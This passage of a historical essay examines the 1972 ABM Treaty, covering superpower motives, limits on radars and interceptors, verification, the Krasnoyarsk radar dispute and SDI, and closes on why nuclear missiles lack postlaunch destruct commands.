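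Pressure from Safeguard may have helped move Moscow toward the American position. Moscow had wanted to limit defenses first and leave offensive missiles for later, while Washington wanted to deal with both. Kissinger negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and on 20 May 1971 Nixon announced that the two governments would work out a missile-defense agreement and some limits on offensive weapons together. But it is hard to know how much Safeguard contributed, since the Soviets had other reasons for wanting an agreement.

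Three junior negotiators, one of them the American Raymond Garthoff, worked out the compromise in April 1972, on a flight back to Helsinki from a ski trip in Lapland. Each side would have one site at its capital and one at a missile field, with about 100 interceptors at each. On 22 April Leonid Brezhnev read these terms to Kissinger in Moscow as if they were an official American proposal. Kissinger had come intending to reject equal terms, and he joked that Garthoff was an adviser to the Soviet delegation, but he accepted them.

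Neither government much wanted the site that it had not already started building. The Soviets had no interest in one at a silo field, and Congress had no interest in one at Washington. In *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the summit, Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the treaty left the country with a "worthless ICBM defense and useless Washington defense that no one wants".

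### What the Soviet government wanted

Three years after Kosygin objected to McNamara's argument, the Soviet government accepted the tightest limit on offer and held to that position for more than a year while the Americans tried to loosen the limit. Historians have few Soviet documents to explain the change. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, and much of it consists of guesses Americans made at the time.

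One likely reason is that the Moscow system wasn't very good. In August 1970 CIA analysts noted that the Soviets had cut back their plans for it considerably, probably because they recognized that an attacker could swamp the defense or exhaust its interceptors. The system may even have put Moscow in more danger by drawing missiles. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), the US Strategic Air Command aimed more than 100 Minuteman missiles at Soviet missile-defense sites in the late 1960s. The Americans estimated in 1969 that the Soviets had 40 to 56 launchers ready. That is about two nuclear missiles for every launcher, although the planners may also have been aiming at suspected sites, such as the Tallinn system.

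The Soviets also had reason to fear the American program more than they valued their own. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) lists several Soviet motives besides agreement with American ideas. Soviet leaders believed the United States had a strong technological edge, could see MIRVs coming, hoped to spend some of the money on the civilian economy, and wanted a treaty that treated them as the Americans' equals. If Laird was right that the United States would win a race in missile defense, the Soviets were wise to avoid one, because they could stop an American system that might have worked by giving up their own, which hardly did.

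The Soviets kept their missile defense around Moscow. In its briefing notes, Kissinger's office anticipated the complaint that this defense gave them some protection against China, Britain and France, which had far fewer missiles than the United States. Like McNamara with his light defense against China, the Soviet government was willing to be vulnerable to the one rival whose missiles it could not stop, but less so to other countries.

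The best evidence that the Soviets had changed their minds about missile defense itself comes from late 1971. On 30 November the Soviet negotiator Aleksander Shchukin proposed that the agreement explicitly ban defending "the territory of the country". Until then the two sides had mostly negotiated over the number of sites. Smith told Kissinger on 8 December that the proposal was evidence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. But six days earlier his own delegation had suggested another explanation, which was that the Soviets disliked American proposals to limit radars and future technologies and might have been offering a broad promise to avoid specific ones. Shchukin also asked why the treaty should forbid new technology that could do the same job more cheaply. That is an odd question from someone who thinks missile defense is dangerous in itself, although he was asking only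 about the permitted sites.

The Soviet government was divided. The American study of May 1969 attributed Moscow's long delay in agreeing to talks to opposition within the government, apparently centered on the military. Two Soviet negotiators secretly wore recording devices to meetings with the Americans so that the military could check that they had given away no secrets. Some Soviet officials may have accepted mutual vulnerability as a policy, while others may simply have lost a dispute over spending.

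### Whether either government chose to be vulnerable

Adler comes closest to saying that they did. In his account, a group of American strategists and scientists developed a theory of arms control in the late 1950s, which held that each side was safer if neither feared a first strike. The American government adopted the theory as a basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union, partly through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met privately. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race. A Soviet-American study group on disarmament began meeting the following year and continued for a decade.

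The timing fits, since the Soviet position changed after several years of these conversations. But the Soviet Union also caught up in missile launchers during those years. By mid-1969 it had about 1,050 ICBM launchers and the United States had 1,054. A country with a small missile force has good reason to want defenses and to be wary of a freeze, but once it has caught up it may want to preserve parity. The Soviets could have learned the American theory from the conversations, or it could have come to suit them once they had caught up, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

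If Adler is right, the treaty is a fairly strong precedent for leaving oneself exposed to a rival, because two hostile governments came to share a belief about what makes war likely and gave something up to act on it. Rivals might come to share a similar belief about weapons that can be halted. That would probably take years, and it would require experts who talk to each other and whose governments listen to them.

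The historian James Cameron puts much more weight on American politics. *The Double Game* describes presidents who hid their real beliefs about nuclear weapons behind the strategic language that voters and Congress wanted to hear. Kennedy and Johnson doubted the buildup but feared that scrapping missile defense would hurt them politically. Nixon wanted to keep both missile defense and the American lead in offensive missiles, but support in Congress and among the public fell abruptly in 1969, forcing him to give up both. Nixon's letter about bringing the talks in line with the budget fits Cameron's account, as does a January 1971 warning from Kissinger's staff that Congress might end Safeguard altogether.

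On this account, Nixon promised not to build something he could not have built anyway, so the treaty is much weaker evidence about whether exposure is rational. The precedent would apply to a halt on weapons that a legislature already refuses to fund, but a halt that a rival can trigger would matter most for weapons that a state has paid for and intends to use.

Congress cannot be the whole explanation, though. It could deny Nixon money year by year, but it did not make him sign a treaty of unlimited duration. He could have accepted a small Safeguard and kept the option of expanding it under a friendlier Congress. By signing, he gave up some of that option in exchange for a Soviet promise. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) gives a broader reason for wanting such promises. Cameron argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their shared dominance, including restless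 allies and the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the search for stable deterrence does not by itself explain the talks. Washington kept improving its nuclear forces partly to reassure those allies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the main purpose was to keep both sides vulnerable.

According to Maurer, the hawks Laird and Packard still believed that the United States would win a race in missile defense, but not while Congress was refusing to pay for it. They expected a treaty to hold the Soviets back in the meantime. Smith and the State Department wanted limits at once and assumed that what was dangerous in 1972 would always be dangerous, while the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open for later. Both groups could support the same text because they had different time frames in mind. Maurer extends the argument in his book *Competitive Arms Control*, writing that a central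 purpose of the talks for American leaders was to steer nuclear competition toward areas of American advantage.

Maurer's explanation has some difficulties. According to NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, which summarizes a later study by Maurer, the first rule of competitive arms control is that Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. Laird thought missile defense was one of them. By the hawks' own standard, the treaty therefore looks like a mistake unless Congress had already made the advantage useless, so Maurer's explanation depends on something like Cameron's. It also doesn't easily explain why Packard backed restrictions on futuristic defenses in August 1971, against the wishes of the Joint Chiefs, since an American lead in technology would presumably have eventually mattered most for those defenses.

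Maurer's account implies that a state may accept exposure to a rival if it expects to be able to end that exposure. Hawks would then insist on a way out of any halt, as they did with the treaty. They would want the weapon's owner to be able to override the rival's halt command, or at least to have the right to remove it after giving notice. Because the rival would know this, it would trust the halt less.

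The record seems to support Cameron's explanation of why Nixon gave up a national defense and Maurer's explanation of why the Pentagon could accept the text. Adler's theorists also mattered, but perhaps less in the White House than in the Senate. The scientists who testified against Safeguard in 1969 had helped create the opposition that limited Nixon's options, and many of them thought a working shield would be dangerous as well as expensive. It is misleading to ask whether "the United States" chose vulnerability, because Nixon and Kissinger did not want it, while Smith and some senators did. Other senators may just have thought Safeguard was a waste of money.

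Kissinger defended the treaty to members of Congress on 15 June 1972 by arguing, much as McNamara had, that limits on defense reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. He may have believed this by then, or he may have been saying what a divided Congress wanted to hear. In Heather Williams's terms, this was acknowledgement in words, though his private papers suggest he held the opposite view.

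### What the treaty prohibited

The two governments had to write rules that neither could easily get around. Article I banned a national defense and preparing a base for one. It also banned defending individual regions, except where the treaty allowed a site. The ban on preparing a base matters because the slowest preparations can look harmless until someone adds the interceptors.

Under the exceptions in Article III, each side could have one site within 150 kilometers of its capital and another within the same radius around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. According to NTI, an agreed statement required the two sites to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that neither side could merge them into one regional defense. A 1974 protocol limited each side to one site.

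The treaty allowed each side only 200 interceptors, while the lighter of the two defenses that McNamara considered in 1966 had 2,300. Even if every interceptor worked, 200 could stop at most 200 warheads, and only those aimed at targets within reach of the two sites. That could still matter if only a few hundred of the other side's warheads survived a first strike, which is one reason both sides wanted large forces that could survive an attack.

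A limit on launchers is of little use if each one can be reloaded quickly. With five reloads each, 100 launchers could fire 600 interceptors. Article V therefore banned rapid-reload systems and launchers that could fire more than one interceptor at a time. An agreed statement also banned interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. Each side could have no more than 15 additional launchers at its test ranges.

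Article V also prohibited developing, testing or deploying defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Mobile launchers are hard to count, and a state could drive a hidden stock of them into position around its cities within days. Systems based at sea or in space could cover far more territory than a fixed site.

Article VI covered weapons that were not officially missile defenses. Both countries had anti-aircraft missiles, the Soviets in the thousands, and American intelligence had worried for years about what the Tallinn system could do. The parties promised not to give such missiles or their radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". Article IX banned transferring missile defenses to other states or deploying them abroad.

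### Radars and breakout

Much of the detailed bargaining was about radars, which the Americans cared about more than the Soviets did. Interceptors cannot defend a whole country without a network of large radars. A state that wanted to break out of the treaty could make interceptors in a factory and store them out of sight, but a large radar is the size of an apartment block and takes years to build, and satellites can photograph it throughout construction.

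Suppose a country needs ten large radars to cover its territory and takes five years to build them, but can produce 2,000 interceptors in two. If the treaty limited only interceptors, the country could build the radars legally, make the interceptors in secret and confront its rival with a nationwide defense at perhaps a few weeks' notice. If the treaty limited radars too, the rival would see the first foundations and have nearly five years to respond, for example by fitting more warheads and decoys to its missiles.

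The treaty permitted radars at the capital in no more than six complexes, each at most three kilometers across. At the silo site, it permitted two large electronically steered radars and 18 smaller ones. Future early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country's territory and face outward. A radar there can detect an incoming attack, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors over the country's interior and is easier for an attacker to reach.

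These rules could not stop a determined government from building a nationwide missile defense, but they made it hard to build one quickly without being seen. The bargain could still work because each side needed only enough warning to make sure its own missiles would get through.

### Weapons nobody had invented yet

The negotiators also had to decide how to treat lasers and other devices that might eventually replace interceptors. J. Graham Parsons, the State Department's representative on the American delegation, admitted that laser weapons sounded like "Buck Rogers", but he had some sympathy with Pentagon officials who did not want to block new technology. Smith wanted the treaty to cover every conceivable system. He told Semenov in September 1971 that otherwise the two sides might limit only launchers, interceptors and radars rather than missile defense as a whole.

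Nixon mostly sided with Smith. In August 1971 he told the delegation to seek a ban on deploying missile defenses that used anything other than interceptors, launchers and radars, and on developing any kind that was mobile or based in space. His instructions still allowed research and development on fixed, land-based lasers, which interested his administration. Burr notes that Nixon forbade the delegation to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid drawing attention to that interest.

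The Soviets at first objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown. The two sides settled the matter in two steps. Garthoff suggested that the definition in Article II should describe a missile defense as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which left room for other parts later. Then, in early 1972, they agreed in a separate statement that if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", the parties would discuss specific limits on them before deployment.

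This was weaker than a plain prohibition in the treaty itself, and its exact meaning would matter a great deal once someone wanted to build such things. But it at least addressed the risk that a ban on existing equipment could become worthless when the equipment changed.

### Checking, complaining and leaving

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Under Article XII, each side checked the other's compliance with its own national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other side's. Both promised not to hide things deliberately, although they did not have to change their existing construction practices.

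Reliance on satellites helps explain the form of the rules. When the Johnson administration first planned for talks, it proposed limiting launchers rather than missiles because launchers were easier to count. A complete ban on missile defense would have been even easier to verify, because a single test would have violated it. Smith favored such a ban, but in 1971 Nixon forbade the delegation to raise it. Maurer reports that the Pentagon was willing to accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating to keep testing and have one working site where the Army could gain experience.

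Article XIII created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise doubts about compliance, discuss ambiguous activities and propose amendments. The commission had no judges and could impose no penalties. A state that received a complaint could choose whether to provide information. Article VIII required each state to dismantle any launcher or radar that exceeded the limits, under agreed procedures.

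The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either party leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The other party could dispute that judgment but not block the withdrawal. Maurer writes that officials at the Pentagon and on Kissinger's staff insisted on spelling out the right to withdraw, while Smith's side and the Soviets thought this unnecessary. A national defense would take several years to build, and the construction would be visible, so a party that received notice would have much longer than six months to react.

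### What each state kept

Both states could accept the treaty because they kept their missiles, submarines and bombers. The interim agreement on offensive arms froze the number of strategic missile launchers for five years, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, but it allowed both sides to modernize them. The United States kept fitting MIRVs to its missiles. The National Security Archive judges that the ABM Treaty prevented a race in missile defenses and may have made the race in offensive forces slightly less intense. This was less than the two states had hoped for in the preamble.

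Keeping those weapons also limited how much each side had to trust the other. If the Soviets had started building a forbidden missile defense in 1975, American missiles would at first have remained just as effective. The danger would have grown slowly as the radars went up, and the United States could have added warheads or left the treaty without needing Moscow's cooperation.

The treaty gave neither side a way to operate or disable the other's weapons. A Soviet official who suspected cheating could study satellite photographs, complain to the commission, recommend building more missiles, or recommend withdrawing from the treaty.

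## 1972 to 1989: compliance disputes and the plan for a space-based shield

For the rest of the Cold War, neither government built the nationwide defense that the treaty forbade, but both kept looking for other ways to reduce the damage the other could do. In 1983, Ronald Reagan announced that he wanted to escape the threat of Soviet missiles altogether.

### One site each

At a summit in 1974, the two governments signed a protocol giving up their second sites, which neither much wanted. The Soviets kept their defense of Moscow, and the Americans kept the site they were building near Grand Forks. According to NTI, each side could switch once to the other kind of site, but only with advance notice and in a year when the treaty was due for its five-year review. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* records that the protocol entered into force in 1976 and that the United States deactivated Grand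 Forks the same year.

The Soviets originally planned 128 interceptors for Moscow but built 64, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). A declassified CIA report says they removed half of the launchers in 1979, leaving 32. But they were also building a large new radar for the system, so they were probably replacing the system rather than giving it up.

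From 1976, the United States had no working defense against long-range missiles, although the treaty allowed a limited one. This is probably the closest either state came to freely choosing to leave itself exposed. The United States gave up little protection, though, since 100 interceptors in North Dakota could have done very little against an attack with thousands of warheads.

### Other ways out of vulnerability

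The treaty left both sides free to improve their counterforce, the ability to destroy the other's nuclear weapons before launch. MIRVs made this much easier. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two accurate warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything can destroy only half of the other's missiles. If each carries ten, 200 missiles are enough to attack all 1,000 silos, and the attacker has 800 left.

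The treaty removed much of the need for MIRVs to penetrate Soviet defenses, but the United States continued the program, and its warheads became more accurate. By 1972 a White House analysis had found that improvements to Minuteman could leave the Soviets with only 35 surviving ICBMs.

Missiles on submarines were supposed to be safe from this kind of attack. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the United States learned to find the submarines. Sound can travel for hundreds of miles through a layer of the deep ocean, so the Navy placed microphones on the seabed to listen for them. Early Soviet missile submarines had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of American targets. The microphones gave the Navy a rough position, and quiet American submarines then followed the Soviet ones, sometimes for an entire patrol. They followed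 so closely that American and Soviet submarines collided at least three times in 1970 alone.

In the 1970s the Soviets responded with longer-range missiles, which their submarines could fire from protected waters near home. The Americans developed new listening equipment and reportedly tapped Soviet undersea cables. When the Soviets deployed mobile ICBMs in the mid-1980s, Reagan ordered an urgent program with the goal of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of those too. The United States therefore kept looking for ways to destroy Soviet retaliatory forces for most of the treaty's first two decades.

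### Did either side settle into vulnerability?

In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Green uses this competition to challenge the theory that secure nuclear arsenals make further competition pointless. He argues that each side's ability to retaliate was more delicate than the theory assumed, so leaders had good reasons to protect their own and threaten their rival's. Even partial success could reassure allies, force the rival to spend money and perhaps give some leverage in bargaining. On his account, American leaders used arms control to cap the number of weapons, where the Soviets were strong, while competing on quality, where the United States was ahead. The defense secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

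Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear strategy, agrees with much of this. He writes in Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable* that Green shows the American government never fully accepted that it should give up counterforce or leave its civilians vulnerable for the sake of stability. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) similarly finds that Washington used the idea of "strategic stability" in the arms-reduction talks of the 1980s to tip the nuclear balance in its favor.

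The evidence about the Soviets is weaker. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, concludes that Moscow neither had nor sought the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike. The Soviet missile program of the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable, but Soviet archives show that American intelligence had overestimated the missiles' accuracy. However, American intelligence also estimated in 1975 that the Soviets probably expected their civil defenses to preserve a political and economic leadership through a nuclear war. Green suspects that Washington was keener than Moscow to escape vulnerability, though he thinks the Soviet military had some interest in it too.

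Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) debate Green's book with him in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*. One of them, Charles Glaser, accepts that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than outside experts had believed, but points out that Soviet land-based missiles were hard to destroy when the submarines were easiest to find. Glaser also notes that Nixon's and Ford's officials said strikingly little about reducing Soviet retaliation, and often wanted accurate missiles simply because the United States was good at making them. Green concedes that the nuclear stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War.

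So American leaders seem to have resisted vulnerability but not escaped it. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, argues that the treaty was still worthwhile because, together with the limits on offensive missiles, it helped avoid an even more wasteful arms race.

The treaty did not limit counterforce, but there is another reason to think its limits on missile defense were useful. Even a modest shield can stop many of the missiles that survive a first strike, so counterforce and missile defense are far more dangerous together than separately. By keeping defenses small, the treaty made counterforce much less useful to an attacker.

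Each side gave up one way of escaping vulnerability but kept working on others, so the treaty is a precedent for that limited concession rather than for accepting vulnerability. The treaty lasted because the other methods never worked well enough.

### Iklé's objection

Some critics thought the two governments should not accept the condition even if it was stable. In January 1973, Fred Iklé, who became head of the US arms-control agency that year, asked in an essay whether nuclear deterrence could last out the century. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon reproduces its main passages in *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Iklé wrote that the method for preventing war rested on "the mass killing of hostages", a form of warfare condemned since the Dark Ages. He thought that phrases like "assured destruction" hid this, and that "assured genocide" would be more honest.

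Iklé also doubted that deterrence would keep working. Winston Churchill had admitted in 1955 that it did not cover lunatics, or a dictator in Hitler's state of mind in his last days. It also did not cover accidents or unauthorized launches. Iklé wanted missile defenses and more precise weapons, and he wanted to drop plans for prompt retaliation because they left no time to check for mistakes.

The moral objection is strong, but it counts more against threatening the other side's cities than against leaving one's own undefended. A country could aim only at military targets and still be vulnerable itself. And a defense that failed to stop most of the missiles would still leave civilians hostage. Iklé's point about accidents is harder to answer, because even a small defense might stop a single missile launched by mistake, and the treaty banned defending the whole country against even that.

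### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan, like Iklé, disliked relying on retaliation. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, when Iklé was a senior Pentagon official, Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of which would operate from orbit.

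Space was attractive because a weapon there might hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys. One hit could then destroy ten warheads, along with the kind of decoys that had defeated Nike-Zeus. But satellites in low orbits keep moving relative to the ground, so at any moment most of them are too far from the launch sites to hit a missile.

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty and now advised Reagan on arms control, proposed two tests that a defense should pass before anyone deployed it. It had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and expanding it had to be cheaper than adding the missiles needed to overcome it. Reagan adopted the tests as policy that year.

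The survival test addresses the danger that a country will strike first in a crisis. Satellites follow predictable paths, so an enemy can plan to shoot them down before doing anything else. If two countries both depended on fragile satellites, whichever fired first could blind or destroy the other's shield while keeping its own, so each would have a reason to attack quickly.

The cost test addresses the arms race by requiring that expanding the defense cost less than the missiles added to overcome it. Suppose that one satellite in ten is within range of the Soviet missile fields at any time, and that each satellite can destroy five missiles. If the Soviets add 100 missiles, the United States needs 20 more satellites within range, which means 200 more in orbit. If each missile costs $50 million, the Soviets have spent $5 billion, and the defense passes only if each satellite costs less than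 $25 million.

A defense that passed Nitze's test would not guarantee that the rival gave up. The test measures whether an arms race would cost the rival more than the defender, but a frightened government may race anyway. McNamara had expected the Soviets to restore their deterrent even if that cost them more than the defense cost the Americans.

Still, the two tests were a reasonable answer to the problem Brennan's plan had faced, which was how to move safely to a world of defenses. In effect, the United States would accept vulnerability until it found a defense that did not make war more likely during the transition. SDI did not produce one before the Cold War ended.

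### The broad and narrow readings

Article V banned developing or testing space-based missile defenses, which seemed to rule out much of what SDI would eventually need to do. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the treaty's definition of a missile defense covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972, namely interceptors, launchers and radars. Under this "broad" reading, systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, were subject only to a separate statement requiring the parties to discuss limits before deployment. The United States could therefore develop and test a laser in orbit without first consulting the Soviets.

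Under the traditional, or "narrow," reading, the treaty defined a missile defense by its purpose, and the words "currently consisting of" just described the equipment of the day. On this reading, Article V banned space-based tests whatever the technology, and the separate statement covered only new kinds of defense at fixed sites on land.

The negotiating history mostly supports the narrow reading. Nixon's instructions of August 1971 had made the same distinction between space-based systems and fixed ground-based lasers, and Garthoff had chosen the word "currently" so that the definition would also cover later inventions. But instructions show only what one side wanted, and because the Soviets had objected early on, supporters of the broad reading could argue that Moscow had never clearly agreed. By 1985 the two governments had switched positions. The Soviets insisted on the wide coverage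 that Smith had asked for, and the Americans denied that they had obtained it.

The administration said that the broad reading was legally correct but that SDI would stay within the narrow one for the time being. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, argued in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading and that a president could not change it alone. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. As with Safeguard, Congress did much to keep the executive within limits that the executive wanted to loosen.

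At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years, but Reagan refused.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States often accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2000) reports that most of the disputes in the first fifteen years concerned ambiguities in the treaty, and that the two governments settled some of them with agreed statements, such as one defining testing "in ABM mode". But the dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, concerned a clear rule in Article VI, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

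The Soviets needed a radar to detect missiles arriving from the northeast. Drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts, Krepon explains in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that a site the treaty permitted, such as Norilsk, had a brutal climate and no infrastructure for construction. Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose a cheaper inland site, and the government prepared a cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

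An American satellite photographed the Soviet radar at Abalakovo in July 1983. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) estimated that it had been under construction for two to two and a half years. The site was about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, and the radar faced across eastern Siberia. The analysts thought the exterior could be complete by 1986. They also judged that the radar was for early warning, because its antennas tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet warning radars, while the radars managing Moscow's defense tilted at 25.

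Others in Washington feared something worse, that the radar could help run a nationwide defense. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*, from 1985, reported that it could act as the "battle manager," directing interceptors toward incoming warheads. The Soviet Union would first have needed those interceptors, and an attacker could have destroyed such a large, fixed radar early in a war. But a government secretly planning to break out of the treaty would have wanted radars of this kind, so the worry had some basis.

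In public, the Soviets continued to say that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and they complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. But in a private note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on arms control, admitted that the radar contradicted Article VI because it faced inward. Eleven months later, a paper by six senior officials, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), suggested offering, as a last resort, to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. That promise would have restrained SDI, which the Soviets feared, and they hoped to get it in return for correcting their violation.

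The Soviets made roughly this offer in public in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* quotes a Soviet official who still denied any violation and said that work had stopped the previous October. The United States refused to offer anything in return for compliance. In August its delegation said in the *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that it had been protesting for more than five years and that no new agreement on strategic arms was possible while the radar stood. It added that it might declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the treaty.

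In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the American secretary of state that the Soviets had built an early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk to save money, and would dismantle it. On 23 October, more than six years after the satellite found the radar, he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports his explanation that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. He had already signed the 1987 paper on what to ask for in return for a concession on the radar.

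### What early detection made possible

The United States could spend six years arguing about the radar because it did not yet pose a threat. In 1985 Kenneth Adelman, then director of the American arms-control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed the country's security. The Pentagon had not asked for extra money for decoys or maneuvering warheads to get past a Soviet defense. It could wait to see whether more radars and interceptors appeared, and buy the decoys and warheads if they did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* argued that the treaty's rules would expose this kind of cheating long before it mattered militarily.

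In September 1988, the American officials Nitze and Timbie advised the secretary of state, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, that the Soviets had to destroy the radar's two antennas and the buildings that held them, rather than just switch it off, so that rebuilding would take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had intended. The power supply and some support buildings could stay.

The system had weaknesses. Clouds and the long Arctic nights had helped hide the site, so the Americans missed the first two years of construction. The treaty's commission also could not order the Soviets to do anything. Krepon attributes the eventual concession to Gorbachev's wish for a treaty reducing strategic forces, which the Americans would not conclude while the radar stood. If the Soviets had not wanted that treaty, the dispute might have gone on much longer.

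Even so, the violation did little military harm and the treaty survived it, because the forbidden activity was slow. But a state that relied on a rival's weapons to stop on command would probably discover cheating only during a fight, when it sent the command and the weapons didn't stop.

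## Why nuclear missiles carry no recall or destruct command

A postlaunch destruct command was the closest nuclear planners came to a halt that a rival could trigger. The United States built one into its test missiles but not into the missiles it kept ready for war. Only American officers were supposed to be able to send the command, but the Air Force reportedly feared that the Soviets would learn to send it too.

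### Bombers, test missiles and missiles in silos

American bombers could turn back. According to the National Security Archive, President Eisenhower approved a system called Positive Control in 1958, under which armed bombers could take off in a crisis and circle in the Arctic until they received orders to attack or go home. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, from the same year, promised "positive assurance" that the bombers would not continue to their targets without a specific order. If that order did not arrive, they would not attack. An enemy might therefore have held them back by jamming their radios, but the Air Force seems to have worried more about losing the bombers on the ground.

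A missile can carry explosives and a radio receiver so that a range safety officer can destroy it if it goes off course on a test flight. *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure* describes how controllers in California did this in July 2011 to an unarmed Minuteman III, the type that the United States keeps in its silos. The Air Force evidently knows how to install this equipment and chooses not to put it on armed missiles.

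The usual explanation comes from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes his statement that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, refused to add a self-destruct device because the Soviets might find a way to blow up every missile in flight. It also quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, who warned that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapon. Power may have been talking about locks rather than explosives, but his worry was much the same.

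No public Air Force document seems to record the refusal. Schlosser obtained many declassified top-secret documents, according to Blair's (2014) review of his book, but the ones Blair describes are about presidents giving generals conditional authority to launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) reports that he searched Air Force and contractor archives for official studies of postlaunch destruction and asked former officials such as McNamara, but found none. SAC could have refused without a study, so this doesn't contradict Schlosser, but it suggests that nobody carefully compared the risk of a stolen command with the risk of a missile launched by mistake.

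### Locks that work before launch

The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) examined the risk of accidental launches in the Minuteman system before the first missiles went on alert. A single network controlled 50 missiles, so one fault or a few disloyal officers might launch them all. The engineers aimed for an extremely low chance of accidental launch, but the committee thought such figures meant very little, because the chance that the engineers had overlooked the worst kind of failure was much higher. The committee recommended a separate system that would keep each missile disabled until an enabling order arrived. This system could also interrupt a "ripple", in which missiles launch one after another, if the first one or two had launched by mistake, but it could not stop those already in flight.

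A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Garwin (1997), in *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, explains that the United States introduced the lock in 1962 and that it is part of the warhead. Without a separate code from higher command, a crew could fire the missile but would get no nuclear explosion. The United States put the first locks on weapons it kept overseas. According to Frankel, thousands of nuclear weapons on American naval vessels still had none in 1990.

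A stolen PAL code is much less useful to an enemy than a stolen destruct code. The enemy would still need to get hold of the weapon to use the PAL code, and the owner's other weapons would work as before. With destruct codes and a transmitter, the enemy could disarm the owner from a distance.

SAC apparently distrusted even locks. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, as recalling that SAC set its Minuteman locks to all zeros and told crews to make sure nobody had changed them. The Air Force has disputed this. By Blair's account, SAC worried less about unauthorized launches than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order. If he is right, SAC may well have also refused to put radio-controlled explosives on its missiles.

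Frankel found that retired submarine commanders were implacably opposed to permissive action links (PALs), which lock a weapon until a code is entered, and uncomfortable with postlaunch destruct. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred the destruct command. It would act only after the captain had launched the missile, so unlike a PAL it could not stop the captain from firing.

### The 1971 accidents agreement

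On 30 September 1971, while still negotiating the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Article 2 requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner must "make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later described this as an international obligation.

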